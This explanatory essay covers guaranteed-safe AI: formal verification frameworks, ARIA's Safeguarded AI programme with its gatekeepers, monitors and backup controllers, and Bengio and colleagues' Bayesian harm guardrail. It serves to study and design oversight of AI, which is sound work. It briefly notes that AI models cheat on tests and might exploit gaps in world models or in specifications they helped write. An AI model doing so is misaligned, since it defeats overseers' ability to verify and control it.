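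Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal goes further than the 2024 paper. Dalrymple and colleagues describe a gate around a particular AI, whereas Tegmark and Omohundro want checks throughout the world's computing hardware, under a mandatory global standard. The 2024 paper accepts a limit on the probability of harm, but Tegmark and Omohundro write of an AGI that "never lies, never escapes and never invents bioweapons". The 2024 paper also treats verification as one part of a portfolio that includes testing, and mentions that guarantees might also come from making an AI's own decision rules readable and proving things about them directly.

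Tegmark and Omohundro also expect that the powerful systems people deploy will mostly not be neural networks, because their inner workings are too messy to verify. Neural networks would discover algorithms, and other tools would turn these into ordinary code with a proof. Tegmark demonstrates this in the talk *Provably Safe AI*. After a network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its method as a Python program. A proof in the verification language Dafny then showed that the program adds any numbers correctly, including ones that were not in the network's training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. Many of the tasks people use neural networks for lack the exact specification that addition has.

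Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this is the only path because no AI, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. But a proof establishes impossibility only for the system it describes. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical weaknesses in the hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro would respond by extending the proofs down to the physics of the chips. That is consistent with their argument, but the plan then depends on rebuilding a large part of the world's hardware before it can protect anyone from an AI that runs elsewhere.

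### Three scales

Because the agendas differ so much, the 2024 paper rates them on three scales, one for each component. A higher level means more safety if the approach works, but is often harder to achieve.

The scale for world models runs from 0 to 5. At level 0 there is no explicit model, and any assumptions about the world are implicit in the AI's training data. Level 1 is a trained simulator that nobody can inspect. The important step is level 3, where human experts have audited the whole model, even if machine learning helped produce it. At level 4, people have formally verified that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics. Level 5 also has no world model, but this is because the specification must hold in every possible world. One system can mix levels. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that its designers might model its sensors very rigorously while accepting a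 much weaker model of how people will react.

The framework grades specifications from level 0 to level 7. Level 2 is a set of rules in ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets. Level 3 is a hand-written formal specification of a limited property, such as a robot never hitting anything. Engineers who design automatic controllers routinely write these. Level 4 has logic at the top but relies on neural networks to recognise things that are hard to define. For example, a rule that a car must stop for pedestrians could be precise and still depend on what the network classifies as a pedestrian. Level 6 is a comprehensive specification written by hand, and level 7 would encode everything that humans might want in all contexts.

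The scale for verifiers runs from 0 to 10, and everything up to level 5 is some form of testing. Level 1 is ad hoc testing. At level 4, an automated tool generates inputs meant to make the system fail, and at level 5 it can also inspect the system's internal states. Level 6 adds a mathematical guarantee that the search would cover every possible input if it ran forever, but it provides no measure of how close the search is to full coverage when it stops.

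This is why the authors ask for level 8 or above. At level 8, a formula gives the share of possible states the search has covered so far, so people who stop early know how much they have missed. Level 9 is a sound bound, meaning the true probability of failure is never higher than the stated figure. A formal proof is the special case in which that figure is zero, relative to the world model. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for humans to read, but the authors think level 9 is enough for formal proofs, since a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof that nobody understands.

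The definition is looser than this because it also accepts "asymptotic" guarantees, which hold only in the limit of unlimited computing power and belong at levels 6 and 7. A system could therefore count as guaranteed safe without meeting the authors' own requirements for strong guarantees.

### Translating C into Rust

The paper's simplest example is translating programs from C to Rust. C, an old programming language, lets a program write past the end of the memory set aside for it, which attackers can exploit. Rust prevents most such errors, so translating old C code would make it more secure. Translating by hand is slow, and an AI might introduce mistakes or a deliberate weakness.

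The untrusted AI is a large language model that writes the Rust program. The specification requires the new program to be equivalent to the old one in every respect that matters and free of listed kinds of security flaw. The world model is small and covers which inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can and cannot do. Dalrymple and colleagues name no particular verifier for this example, but a formal proof that a proof checker accepts would reach level 9. People could then use the Rust program without reading its code or trusting the language model that wrote it.

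The two parts of the specification can conflict. For example, a C program might copy a user's name into a space with room for 63 characters and then print a greeting. For the name Ada, the Rust translation should print the same greeting. But if someone enters 200 characters, the C program overwrites adjacent memory, and an equivalent Rust program would have to reproduce that flaw. Requiring equivalence only for names that fit would resolve the conflict, but the specification would then not determine whether the Rust program should shorten a longer name, reject it or print a different name. The AI may choose any of these, provided it avoids the listed flaws.

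Equivalence between a program and its translation is hard to define in general, because the two may have very different structures and the specification may cover only part of what the original does. As of 2024, researchers had solved only simple cases, such as translating programs that compute a result and change nothing else. Translation is still close to the most favourable case for the framework, since the original program supplies most of the specification.

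The other examples include self-driving cars, household robots, medical diagnosis and stabilising the climate. Their specifications are much vaguer. The household robot is to help people while "ensuring no harm comes to humans", and the medical agent is to offer "precise and effective treatment recommendations". Someone would have to translate these aims from ordinary language into mathematics before anyone could prove a theorem about them.

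### When the world model is wrong

Dalrymple and colleagues' formula for an imperfect world model, quoted earlier, gives a lower bound of (1 − ε)^n on confidence in a proof over n steps, where ε is the maximum chance of a model error at each step. The model is right at the first step with probability at least 1 − ε, at the first two with probability at least (1 − ε)², and at all n with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The proof applies as long as the model is right.

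With an ε of one in a million, confidence over 1,000 steps is about 99.9 percent. A controller that makes ten decisions a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes. In 28 hours it takes about a million, and confidence falls to about 37 percent. This is one reason to approve a system for only short periods.

The limit ε must hold at each step even given that nothing has gone wrong so far. Otherwise, the formula can overstate the chance of a run without errors. For example, a model that is certain to be wrong exactly once in 1,000 steps, at an unpredictable step, has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong at any given step. Using that figure in the formula gives a 37 percent chance that the model is right throughout, but the actual chance is zero. In other respects the formula is conservative. It counts every error in the model as a failure, although many errors would be harmless, and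 errors that tend to occur together leave more runs with no error at all.

A harder problem is estimating ε. Engineers might base it on how often the model fails in ordinary use, but an AI that searches for good plans may go beyond ordinary use. The evolved aircraft controllers found the one range of forces at which the simulator's arithmetic broke down, and an estimate of ε from normal landings would have been useless there. The formula also assumes that the specification is right and the proof is valid.

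### Can anyone model the physical world well enough?

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) is the most detailed criticism of the framework. Dickson argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like complete sets of formal rules, and that even if they did, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. One of Dickson's examples is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars with formally verified software. The guarantee covered the software running as designed, but not the landing or a short circuit in the computer.

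Omohundro replied to Dickson that physicists have a complete formal account of everyday phenomena in the Standard Model and general relativity, and that each branch of engineering has its own formal models. This reply fails for biology. The 2024 paper, which Omohundro co-authored, concedes that even a perfect model of physics would be insufficient, because whether a molecule is toxic depends on facts about human cells that nobody can deduce from physics alone. Omohundro's better reply is that people can design systems whose safety is easy to prove, so they don't need to verify whatever already exists. This works for chips, software and machinery, but not for the human body, which nobody designed to be verifiable.

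Ammann argues that a model can be useful without being exact. A model that states only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature. Everything the model rules out must be impossible. Such a model is called a sound overapproximation because it allows for everything that can happen and possibly more. It does not need complete measurements, since it can cover a range of starting conditions. Nobody can predict people's behaviour precisely, but the model can list everything they might do, and the verifier must then show that the system is safe in each case.

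This answers the objection that a model is never a perfect copy of the world. It leaves open how anyone would know that a particular model is sound, because soundness is a claim about the world that no proof inside the model can establish. Ammann gives the example of a table-tennis robot from Google DeepMind. Its designers trained it in simulation and represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulation was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players, but Ammann notes that nobody had proved a limit on the error. A sound model can also be too cautious to be useful. A driving model in which any pedestrian might leap in front of the car at any moment is sound, but a car that had to be safe in that model could hardly drive through a town.

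Dalrymple and colleagues argue more generally that if dangerous AI is possible, sufficiently accurate world models should be possible too, because an AI can be a serious danger only if it can predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably. The argument has some force, but an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for one plan to work, whereas a guarantee requires a model that covers every way things could go wrong. At the levels Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, people must also be able to audit that model.

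The framework's proponents also point out that every approach to AI safety rests on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This helps a regulator who wants to challenge the assumptions, but it doesn't make them more likely to hold.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one described in the proof, with no hidden backdoor or manufacturing defect. Ammann replies that cryptographic methods can tie a proof to a particular system, and that tamper-resistant hardware can show whether anyone has altered that system. These measures address substitution and later tampering, but users must still trust that the hardware left the factory without defects.

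### Can anyone specify harm?

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the person who follows it, and people disagree about borderline cases. A developer could instead require that the AI never give advice it believes to be harmful, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the AI's beliefs.

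Ammann thinks the framework suits fields that are scientifically well understood and not chaotic, such as electrical grids and supply chains. Ammann does not defend guarantees for chatbots because, in Ammann's view, language is too open a domain. In the suitable fields, a specification can list forbidden states without defining harm in general. The task becomes a reach-avoid problem, in which the system has to reach a goal while staying out of those states. This is plausible for a power grid, where engineers already write such rules.

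Ammann's reply succeeds by conceding part of Dickson's objection, that nobody should expect chatbots that provably never misinform. Tegmark and Omohundro's AGI that provably never lies would need such a guarantee, so the objection still applies to their version.

It also applies to systems whose effects spread widely. Proving that a program resists attack is a large but well-defined task, because the proof covers only that program. Proving that the program will never damage anything else on the internet would require a description of everything else on the internet, including flaws nobody has discovered yet. Ammann's examples mostly avoid this problem by keeping each application narrow. The hope is that people will use the same tools to build many narrow applications, and that these will together secure much of the infrastructure a hostile AI might attack.

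Some critics think the limits are matters of principle. Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* argues that specifying correct behaviour faces fundamental barriers, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, so it does not rule out verification in easier ones, and Omohundro's point that systems can be designed to be easy to verify applies here too. Problems in NP also have certificates that are quick to check, so untrusted AI might be worth using on them.

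### The cost of proof

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who commented on a draft of the 2024 paper, gave a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI that writes verified software but does not accept it as a substitute for other work on AI safety. A developer who built only verified tools would lose out to competitors who built generally capable AI. Hatfield-Dodds also thinks that proving things about biology would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and says that about 40 percent of the RNA in the human body is still unidentified.

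The supporters' main answer was that AI would make proofs much easier to produce. Ammann cited miniF2F, a standard set of mathematical problems, where the share solved by AI provers had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year. Omohundro told Dickson that several experts expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. These forecasts were too modest, since Alpöge and Claude published their proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November of that year.

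But Dickson had already granted that AI would probably help with proofs, and objected that the hardest work comes earlier, in writing the model and the specification. Ammann expects AI to help there as well, by suggesting parts of a model and producing examples that expose its gaps, while human experts audit the result. Experience in 2026 suggests that auditing will be the slow part. The definitions behind the classification of finite simple groups were hard to audit, even though they describe purely mathematical objects. A model of a national power grid would be harder, because the auditors would also have to compare it with the grid.

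On competition, Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the cost falls over time. A company that relies on testing has to repeat the tests for each new AI, whereas a world model and a specification, once built, can be reused for many AIs. The argument is convincing for a field like power distribution, where the problem changes little from year to year. It does not help with general-purpose assistants. Hatfield-Dodds sees the competition there, and Ammann leaves such assistants outside the framework's scope.

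### What the word "guaranteed" promises

Dickson also complains that supporters promise too much, writing as if they could guarantee a failure rate of zero for complex systems in the physical world. Dickson would find it more reasonable if they claimed only to produce rough estimates of failure rates.

Ammann calls the choice between certainty and a rough estimate a false one, because there are sound bounds in between, such as a proof that the chance of a component exceeding 15°C is at most 1 percent. This is an accurate description of the 2024 paper, whose definition includes such bounds, but it is too generous to the movement as a whole. *Provably safe systems* promises that there are things an AI will "never" do, and Dickson's complaint fits that paper well.

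Dickson has a stronger point about adversaries. A 1 percent chance of failure may be acceptable for a component that overheats by accident, but not for a DNA synthesiser if an attacker can keep trying until it produces a dangerous pathogen. For the threats that motivate the framework, the bound therefore has to be extremely close to zero and hold against an opponent who is looking for exceptions. Ammann's reply does not show that such bounds are achievable for physical systems.

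Ammann claims less for the framework than its name suggests. It is meant for AI that is too dangerous to deal with directly but not capable enough to discover new physical principles by reasoning alone. An AI that could discover such principles might exploit physics that the world model leaves out. For AI below that level, Ammann argues only that the approach deserves serious investment, and the objections do not refute that.

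### SafePlanBench

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI* estimates that only 10 to 100 people work on the field full time. SafePlanBench is one of the field's few direct tests on AI agents, here meaning language models that carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. It is a project by the computer scientist Agustín Martinez Suñé and Tan Zhi-Xuan, a co-author of the 2024 paper.

Martinez Suñé and Tan use a language model to translate the user's instructions into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, rather than to make the plan itself, as is usual. A PDDL description lists the objects, the possible actions, what must be true before each action and what changes after it. A conventional program called a symbolic planner then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking any safety constraint. The PDDL description of the actions serves as the world model,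 and the constraints serve as the specification. No separate verifier has to check the plan, because the planner only produces plans that satisfy the constraints.

*Seeking funding to develop and evaluate a new benchmark*, the project's page on the crowdfunding site Manifund, describes the tests. A robot moves between rooms, picking up objects and putting them down. A generator creates problems with any chosen number of rooms, objects and safety constraints, so researchers can make the tasks steadily harder. A constraint might forbid the robot from carrying a certain object into a certain room. The plan was to compare the method with language models that do their own planning, such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and the reasoning model o1. The smallest useful set of experiments would cost about $1,500, tests of ordinary models about $5,000 and tests of reasoning models about $9,000.

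The published results include no numbers. In the abstract of a talk announced in *GS AI Seminar January 2025* (Lummis, 2024), Martinez Suñé reports that the method ensured safety even under severe changes to the input and deliberate attacks, where ordinary planning by language models fell short. These experiments used a smaller, preliminary benchmark. Without numbers, readers can't tell how often the language model mistranslated an instruction, which is the method's main weakness. If the model leaves out a constraint or describes an action wrongly, the planner will produce a plan that is safe only according to that faulty translation.

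Martinez Suñé has since closed the project and folded it into research funded by ARIA, the British agency behind Safeguarded AI. Manifund lists one concrete outcome, a theoretical paper on a different kind of AI. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) study reinforcement learning, in which an AI learns by trial and error to maximise a reward. As it learns, it often builds an estimate of how much reward it can expect from each state, called a value function.

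A supermartingale is a quantity that, on average, never rises from one step to the next. For example, if a measure of the distance to a goal can't go below zero and falls on average by at least a fixed amount at each step, the system is certain to reach the goal eventually. Such a measure is a certificate that people can check one step at a time, without following every possible future. Abate and colleagues prove that, with the right choice of reward, the value function of an AI that meets its specification with probability one already contains a certificate of this kind. Training could then produce the proof as a by-product. Their experiments cover only systems with finitely many states, although the theorem also holds for infinite and continuous ones.

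Nguyen's *VerAct* tests a similar design, in which a language model proposes actions and a symbolic program checks them against rules such as limits on medication or spending. Over 28,080 trials with four language models, the agents completed 80.1 percent of their tasks and never broke a constraint. A rival method that uses generated code as safeguards succeeded in only 15.4 percent. Letting language models check their own actions made performance 41 percent worse, mostly because they confused the order of events or made arithmetic mistakes.

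The zero is not very surprising, because a working checker blocks every action that breaks a rule. The trials therefore mainly confirm that the program has no obvious bugs, and they can't show that the rules were the right ones. The 80.1 percent is more informative, because it shows that agents can still do most of their work with such a checker in place.

Language models have also become much better at planning. In an invited talk at ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026), Jendrik Seipp reported that the latest models beat the strongest conventional planners on several benchmarks. Seipp still advises against using them as planners in most cases. Having a model write components for a conventional planner is faster and cheaper, and it can preserve guarantees such as finding the best possible plan.

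## Britain's Safeguarded AI programme

In 2024 the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, set out to turn the framework into working systems. Its £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, began under David Dalrymple, first author of the 2024 position paper. ARIA said the original goal was to give AI the kind of quantitative safety guarantees that people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

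*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's founding thesis, proposed judging success by whether an AI with a guarantee could beat existing operations on both performance and robustness in at least one narrow field, and whether using it throughout that field would be worth billions of pounds. The suggested fields included electricity grids, supply chains, clinical trials and mobile phone networks.

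### The gatekeeper workflow

Dalrymple planned to start from a general-purpose AI model and adapt copies of it for different jobs. Some copies would help human experts write a world model and a specification. These copies would be only about as capable as people, and humans would review every change they proposed, much as programmers review code. Groups with a stake in the outcome would decide how much risk to accept.

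Another copy, possibly far more capable than any human, would become the controller that runs the system. Its training would favour neural networks that are easy to verify. Another AI would search for a certificate showing that the controller meets the specification, and a formally verified proof checker would check the certificate. People would deploy the controller only if the certificate passed. Dalrymple calls this arrangement a "gatekeeper".

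The certificate must show that the probability of an unsafe outcome stays below a limit for every starting condition in a stated range, even if the range contains infinitely many. For a power grid, the proof would have to cover every combination of demand, wind and equipment faults in the range, including combinations that have never occurred.

One specification in the thesis requires the AI to have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming somebody who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. To apply this, the verifier compares each possible future with the AI to the same future without it. Suppose a storm cuts off a hospital's electricity. The harm doesn't count against the AI if the hospital would have lost power anyway, but it does if the AI had diverted the hospital's supply elsewhere.

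The comparison would have to be with the controls already in use, because a grid that nobody controls soon fails. If "doing nothing" meant leaving the grid alone, almost any controller would pass.

### Monitors and backup controllers

Proving in advance that a neural network is safe in every situation may take far too much computation. Dalrymple's alternative is the black-box simplex architecture, in which a simpler backup controller can take over. Ammann illustrated this architecture with a car.

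The verifier allows an action only if the backup would still be very likely to recover afterwards. If the check fails or runs out of time, the backup takes over at once. The verifier has already confirmed, one step earlier, that the backup could recover from the current position. The safety proof therefore works by induction. The system starts in a recoverable position, and each step either keeps it in one or hands control to the backup. The proof doesn't depend on how the main controller chooses its actions, so that controller can be a black box. Because recovery is only "very likely", a complete guarantee also has to limit the chance of failure over the whole run.

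In a revised version of *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks for the backup to have stronger guarantees than the main controller, and in more situations, even if it performs worse. This is useful because both controllers' guarantees depend on a world model. A separate monitor would check for departures from that model. If power lines got hotter than the model covers, the monitor could raise an alarm, but the backup would help only if its proof still applied at those temperatures.

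### Three technical areas

Dalrymple divided the programme into three areas, each meant to answer a common objection. The first, scaffolding, addressed the claim that nobody can formally specify safety in the real world. Its researchers would build a language for models, specifications and certificates, along with tools that experts in other fields could use without being mathematicians. The second, machine learning, addressed the claim that AI with guarantees could never compete with ordinary AI. Its researchers would use simulation to train a controller that had a proven safety bound and outperformed controllers without one. The third, applications, addressed the claim that nobody would use such systems, by getting an organisation to adopt one in its real operations.

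ARIA offered £14.2 million for the software platform and its user interface, and Innovate UK Business Connect expected this money to fund three to six teams. ARIA reserved £18 million for machine learning, according to the funding page of its *Safeguarded AI* programme, and meant to give all of it to one non-profit organisation. Up to five teams received funding to spend three and a half months writing full proposals.

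Dalrymple wanted that organisation to work in secret, because the same methods would also make AI easier to misuse. Its board would have decided what to publish or release, with the sole mission of ensuring that AI's benefits to humanity substantially exceeded its risks.

The revised thesis also relaxed the mathematical standard. Dalrymple originally wanted sound bounds, level 9 on the position paper's scale for verifiers. The revision also allowed estimates that become correct only with unlimited computing time, provided the verifier searched for worst cases. That is level 7, below the level 8 that the position paper recommends for strong guarantees.

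The programme was also meant to change what companies and governments thought possible. Dalrymple used a simplified model from game theory in which each of them chooses between racing ahead with unconstrained AI and waiting until AI with guarantees has made the world safe enough. The longer the wait and the smaller the profits in the meantime, the stronger the temptation to race. Dalrymple assumed that they currently expected the wait to take 30 years of research, with guaranteed AI earning 3 percent of what unconstrained AI would. A successful programme might change that to 13 years and 6 percent. The model then becomes a "stag hunt", in which cooperating is the best choice for each player as long as the others cooperate too. These figures are assumptions, but they show why a demonstration on something like a power grid mattered for AI safety in general: it would be evidence that waiting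 was a viable choice.

### Power grids and drug supply chains

Dalrymple looked for applications that experts already understood and that were hard mainly because they had many interacting parts. Small changes in the starting conditions should not make the outcome unpredictable. Each application also needed versions of increasing size, from trivial to beyond current methods, and an existing solution to compare with the new one.

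Grid balancing fits this description well. Operators have to keep supply equal to demand from moment to moment. They forecast demand, schedule power stations in advance and hold some capacity in reserve in case one fails. Storage and renewable energy make this harder. The thesis lists dispatching power in real time, forecasting demand, planning new transmission lines and keeping network models up to date as households install solar panels. Keeping the models up to date is partly a verification problem, because a proof based on an old model may not apply to the current grid.

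The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that ARIA had chosen nine application teams by April 2025. Dei Vilkinsons and Ciaran Morinan of the start-up HASH lead one of the projects, SAILS, which is about pharmaceutical supply chains. Drug makers must decide how much to produce and where to send it before they know the demand. Patients go without if they send too little, and drugs may expire if they send too much. Planners usually rely on forecasts and keep spare stock in case these are wrong. Under the gatekeeper plan, an AI planner would come with a proven limit on the probability of a stated failure, such as a hospital running out of a drug.

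According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, the SAILS team interviewed more than 80 people who work in these supply chains. It then built a library and mathematical models of supply chain processes, identified the most promising uses for AI, and began working with industrial partners to build and test products. These are the first steps of the gatekeeper workflow. The reported results don't include an AI planner with a certificate, or a comparison with human planners.

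That is roughly what Dalrymple had planned for the first phase, in which teams would find out what users needed and draft models by hand while other researchers built the tools. A second phase was to produce the guaranteed systems, but ARIA dropped it.

### The change of course

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled the machine-learning area shortly before applications for the £18 million closed. Dalrymple explained the decision in an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than Dalrymple expected. General-purpose AI now seemed likely to soon have many of the abilities the non-profit was supposed to develop, so a dedicated team was worth much less. Dalrymple told colleagues that ARIA would probably select none of the applicants. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't stop immediately,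 and the chief executive agreed.

ARIA moved the £18 million to the scaffolding area, now called tooling, and widened the area's focus beyond controllers for physical systems. The tools would also verify software and hardware and help people audit the work of many AI agents. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect connections over the internet. Many connections in power grids, water systems and air traffic control have moved from dedicated wires to the internet, where attackers can reach them.

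Dalrymple also hoped that AI companies would train their models on the new tools, which ARIA would release as open source. Models find it harder to cheat on proofs than on tests, and better models would in turn make the tools more useful. But this leaves AI companies to develop the abilities that Dalrymple had wanted to entrust to a secure non-profit with a board devoted to the public benefit.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of applications as well, although existing projects could finish and a few might receive extensions. The applications were meant to demonstrate a safer alternative to giving everyone access to a general-purpose chatbot. ARIA explained that this plan assumed developers might keep high-risk AI, which people can use for good or harm, off the open market, and that it now considers this assumption false.

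Dalrymple became a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's new thesis of May 2026, attributes the change to faster progress in AI and to a lower chance that countries will agree in time to use powerful AI only through gatekeepers. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient to whatever AI people release.

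### Tools for fleets of AI agents

Ammann observes that AI agents now write software much faster than people can verify it. The programme would therefore have large numbers of agents write proofs too. Existing proof software was designed for humans, who mostly work on one text file at a time. The new system would store programs, specifications and proofs as structured objects in a shared database. An agent could add a theorem only with a valid proof, and the system would check just the new material. Each agent would work on its own copy, so thousands could try different approaches without waiting for one another.

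The agents would do the proofs, so people would work mostly on the specifications and assumptions. Ammann wants tools that draw people's attention to hidden assumptions, unusual cases and decisions that only humans should make. A small team could then direct and audit a much larger number of agents. Other researchers are studying how the people affected by a system can agree on its specification, and how a regulator can tell whether a proof applies to the system actually in use.

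The mathematical work on models of the physical world continues. The active theory projects listed in ARIA's *Funded projects* include Mirco Giacobbe's research on supermartingale certificates and Alessandro Abate's research on certifying AI agents. The programme's applications are currently in cybersecurity, but Ammann still includes main controllers with monitors and backups among the systems it may verify once its tools are mature.

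### The turn to cybersecurity

On 20 May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for verified security software. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), argues that attackers currently have an advantage because defenders must protect every entry point, while an attacker needs only one. AI makes this worse by finding weaknesses faster. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 weaknesses in the Firefox browser in two weeks.

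ARIA thinks that proof could reverse attackers' advantage over defenders. Someone who attacks a program over a network has to find an input that makes it behave in a way its designers did not intend. If a proof shows that no such input exists, this kind of attack cannot succeed. The framework is much easier to apply here than in a hospital or a city, because the world model only has to describe code, hardware and the messages that reach them. HACMS, an earlier American military project, showed that verified software could withstand determined attacks on real vehicles.

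The argument covers only what ARIA calls "pure cyber". It leaves out attackers who deceive staff, exploit badly configured systems, tamper with software before delivery or measure physical signals from a computer. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the cost. Proofs about a program's source code may also miss flaws that arise when a compiler translates it for the machine, or flaws in the processor itself. ARIA wants proofs to extend down to the hardware, but for many processors the only descriptions of their behaviour are long and sometimes ambiguous documents.

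Teams work in eight-week cycles. For six weeks, a "blue team" builds a component and proves that it meets a stated specification against stated threats. An independent "red team", which can watch all of this work, then spends a week trying to break the component. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and chooses its next target. The attacks directly test what the proof leaves uncertain, such as whether the list of threats is missing a real one, although a week without a successful attack does not show that none is possible.

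ARIA had planned to fund three to six blue teams and one red team. It later funded eight projects with £22 million, whose targets range from software for containing AI agents to code on millions of Android phones. It also opened a rolling call for more blue teams. The first cycle was due to start on 1 September 2026, which would put the first attacks in mid-October. ARIA's descriptions of the projects so far cover what they could achieve and include no red-team findings.

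### Did AI progress make the original plan unnecessary?

The programme's leaders were right that AI would become good at writing proofs without their help. In November 2026, *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reported that Google DeepMind's agents had written over three million lines of checked proof about the messaging app Signal. The proofs cover its core cryptographic protections down to individual machine instructions. A team with £18 million in funding would have struggled to add much to this.

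In the cancelled work, the non-profit was supposed to train AI not only to write proofs but also to build models of physical systems, reason consistently about them, and produce controllers and backups that could pass verification. Proofs about software don't show that general-purpose AI can do these other things. Dalrymple predicted only that "many" of the necessary abilities would soon arrive anyway, and the programme no longer has an area devoted to testing that prediction.

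ARIA dropped its demonstration of a gatekeeper for a power grid because developers were already releasing powerful AI without gatekeepers and governments seemed unlikely to stop them. AI progress therefore doesn't explain all of the retreat, since better AI should have made such a gatekeeper easier to build and strengthened the case for trying. The decision leaves two of the objections in the 2024 thesis unanswered, because nobody in the programme has yet shown that a controller with a guarantee can outperform ordinary ones on a complex physical system, or that an organisation would adopt it.

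The new aim is also narrower. A gatekeeper was meant to control what a powerful AI could do, whereas a verified firewall blocks one route by which an AI, or a person using one, could attack. Many such components could make a hostile AI much less dangerous. Defence against rogue AI was also a goal in the 2024 thesis, but the plan then was to use guaranteed AI for that defence and to hold back other AI until the defence worked.

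Cybersecurity is still a reasonable choice because it is urgent, its specifications are relatively clear, and attackers can test the results within weeks. Ammann hopes to return to energy, transport and medical devices later, and is considering another call for applications in 2027. There is little time for this because the programme ends in December 2027.

Ammann also acknowledges that the programme's benefits depend on "how aligned and reliable these systems are". A proof checker can reject an invalid proof, but it can't make an AI search hard for a valid one or detect that a specification an AI helped to write leaves something out. In 2024 Dalrymple planned to reduce the risk of such omissions by limiting the AIs that help with models and specifications to roughly human ability. Ammann's thesis sets no such limit, and under it a few people would audit the work of a large fleet of AIs.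 The programme therefore continues to monitor whether alignment methods keep working as AI improves, and whether it can assume that the leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

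## Bounding the probability of harm when the world model is uncertain

The gatekeeper that Dalrymple planned relies on a world model that experts have reviewed and accepted. Sometimes several models fit all the evidence so far but predict different outcomes for a new action, so nobody can say which model is right.

Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which nobody can justifiably assign a single probability. A roll of a fair die involves only ordinary risk, because everyone knows the odds. Uncertainty about whether a new drug will harm patients unlike any in its trials is closer to Knightian.

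*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to limit harm without settling on one model of the world. The AI keeps many candidate theories and weighs them by the evidence. A program called a guardrail checks each action just before the AI takes it, and blocks the action if its chance of harm is too high under a plausible theory.

The problem is like one facing a committee of wise people who each have a different theory. All the theories fit the data and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. If the members average their estimates of the danger, the result may be too low. If they adopt the highest estimate, the true danger cannot exceed it. Real theories are not all equally plausible, so the method also needs a way to select which ones to consider.

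### Theories, evidence and harm

A theory, written τ, assigns a probability to everything the AI might observe. The true theory is τ*. Each theory starts with a prior probability P(τ), and the data D then change it by Bayes' rule:

P(τ | D) is proportional to P(τ) × P(D | τ)

P(D | τ) is the probability of the data D if theory τ is true, so a theory gains weight when the data are likely under it. The resulting weight, P(τ | D), is the theory's posterior probability.

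The variable H is 1 if harm occurs and 0 otherwise. The context x consists of the current situation and the proposed action, so P(H = 1 | x, τ, D) is the probability that the action causes harm if τ is true. The guardrail rejects the action if its estimate of this probability is above a threshold C.

### When observations are independent

The simpler of the paper's two main results assumes that every observation is an independent draw from the same distribution, like repeated rolls of one die. A theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate. This requires that the theories form a finite or infinite list, that no two describe the same distribution, and that the true theory is on the list with a prior probability above zero.

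For each proposed action, the guardrail finds the theory with the largest product of posterior and chance of harm, P(τ | D) × P(H = 1 | x, τ, D). This is the cautious theory, written τ′ here. Bengio and colleagues prove that after some number N of observations,

P(H = 1 | x, τ*, D) ≤ P(H = 1 | x, τ′, D)

The action is no more dangerous than the cautious theory implies. This follows because, with enough data, the true theory has the highest posterior. The cautious theory's posterior is therefore no larger than the true theory's, but its posterior multiplied by its probability of harm is at least as large, so its probability of harm must be at least as large too.

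The theorem proves that N exists but does not show how large it is. Without further assumptions about the theories, nobody can tell whether the AI has seen enough data for the bound to hold.

### When observations depend on one another

An AI that acts in the world changes what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent. The posterior of the true theory may then never approach 1, but it is unlikely to fall very far. The proof shows that 1 divided by this posterior is a supermartingale, so on average it never rises. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price. If the price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise people could expect to profit by buying the share and waiting.

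For any small δ, there is at least a 1 − δ probability that the posterior of the true theory always stays above δ × P(τ*), where P(τ*) is the theory's prior. For example, if the prior is 10 percent and δ is 5 percent, there is at least a 95 percent chance that the posterior never drops below 0.5 percent.

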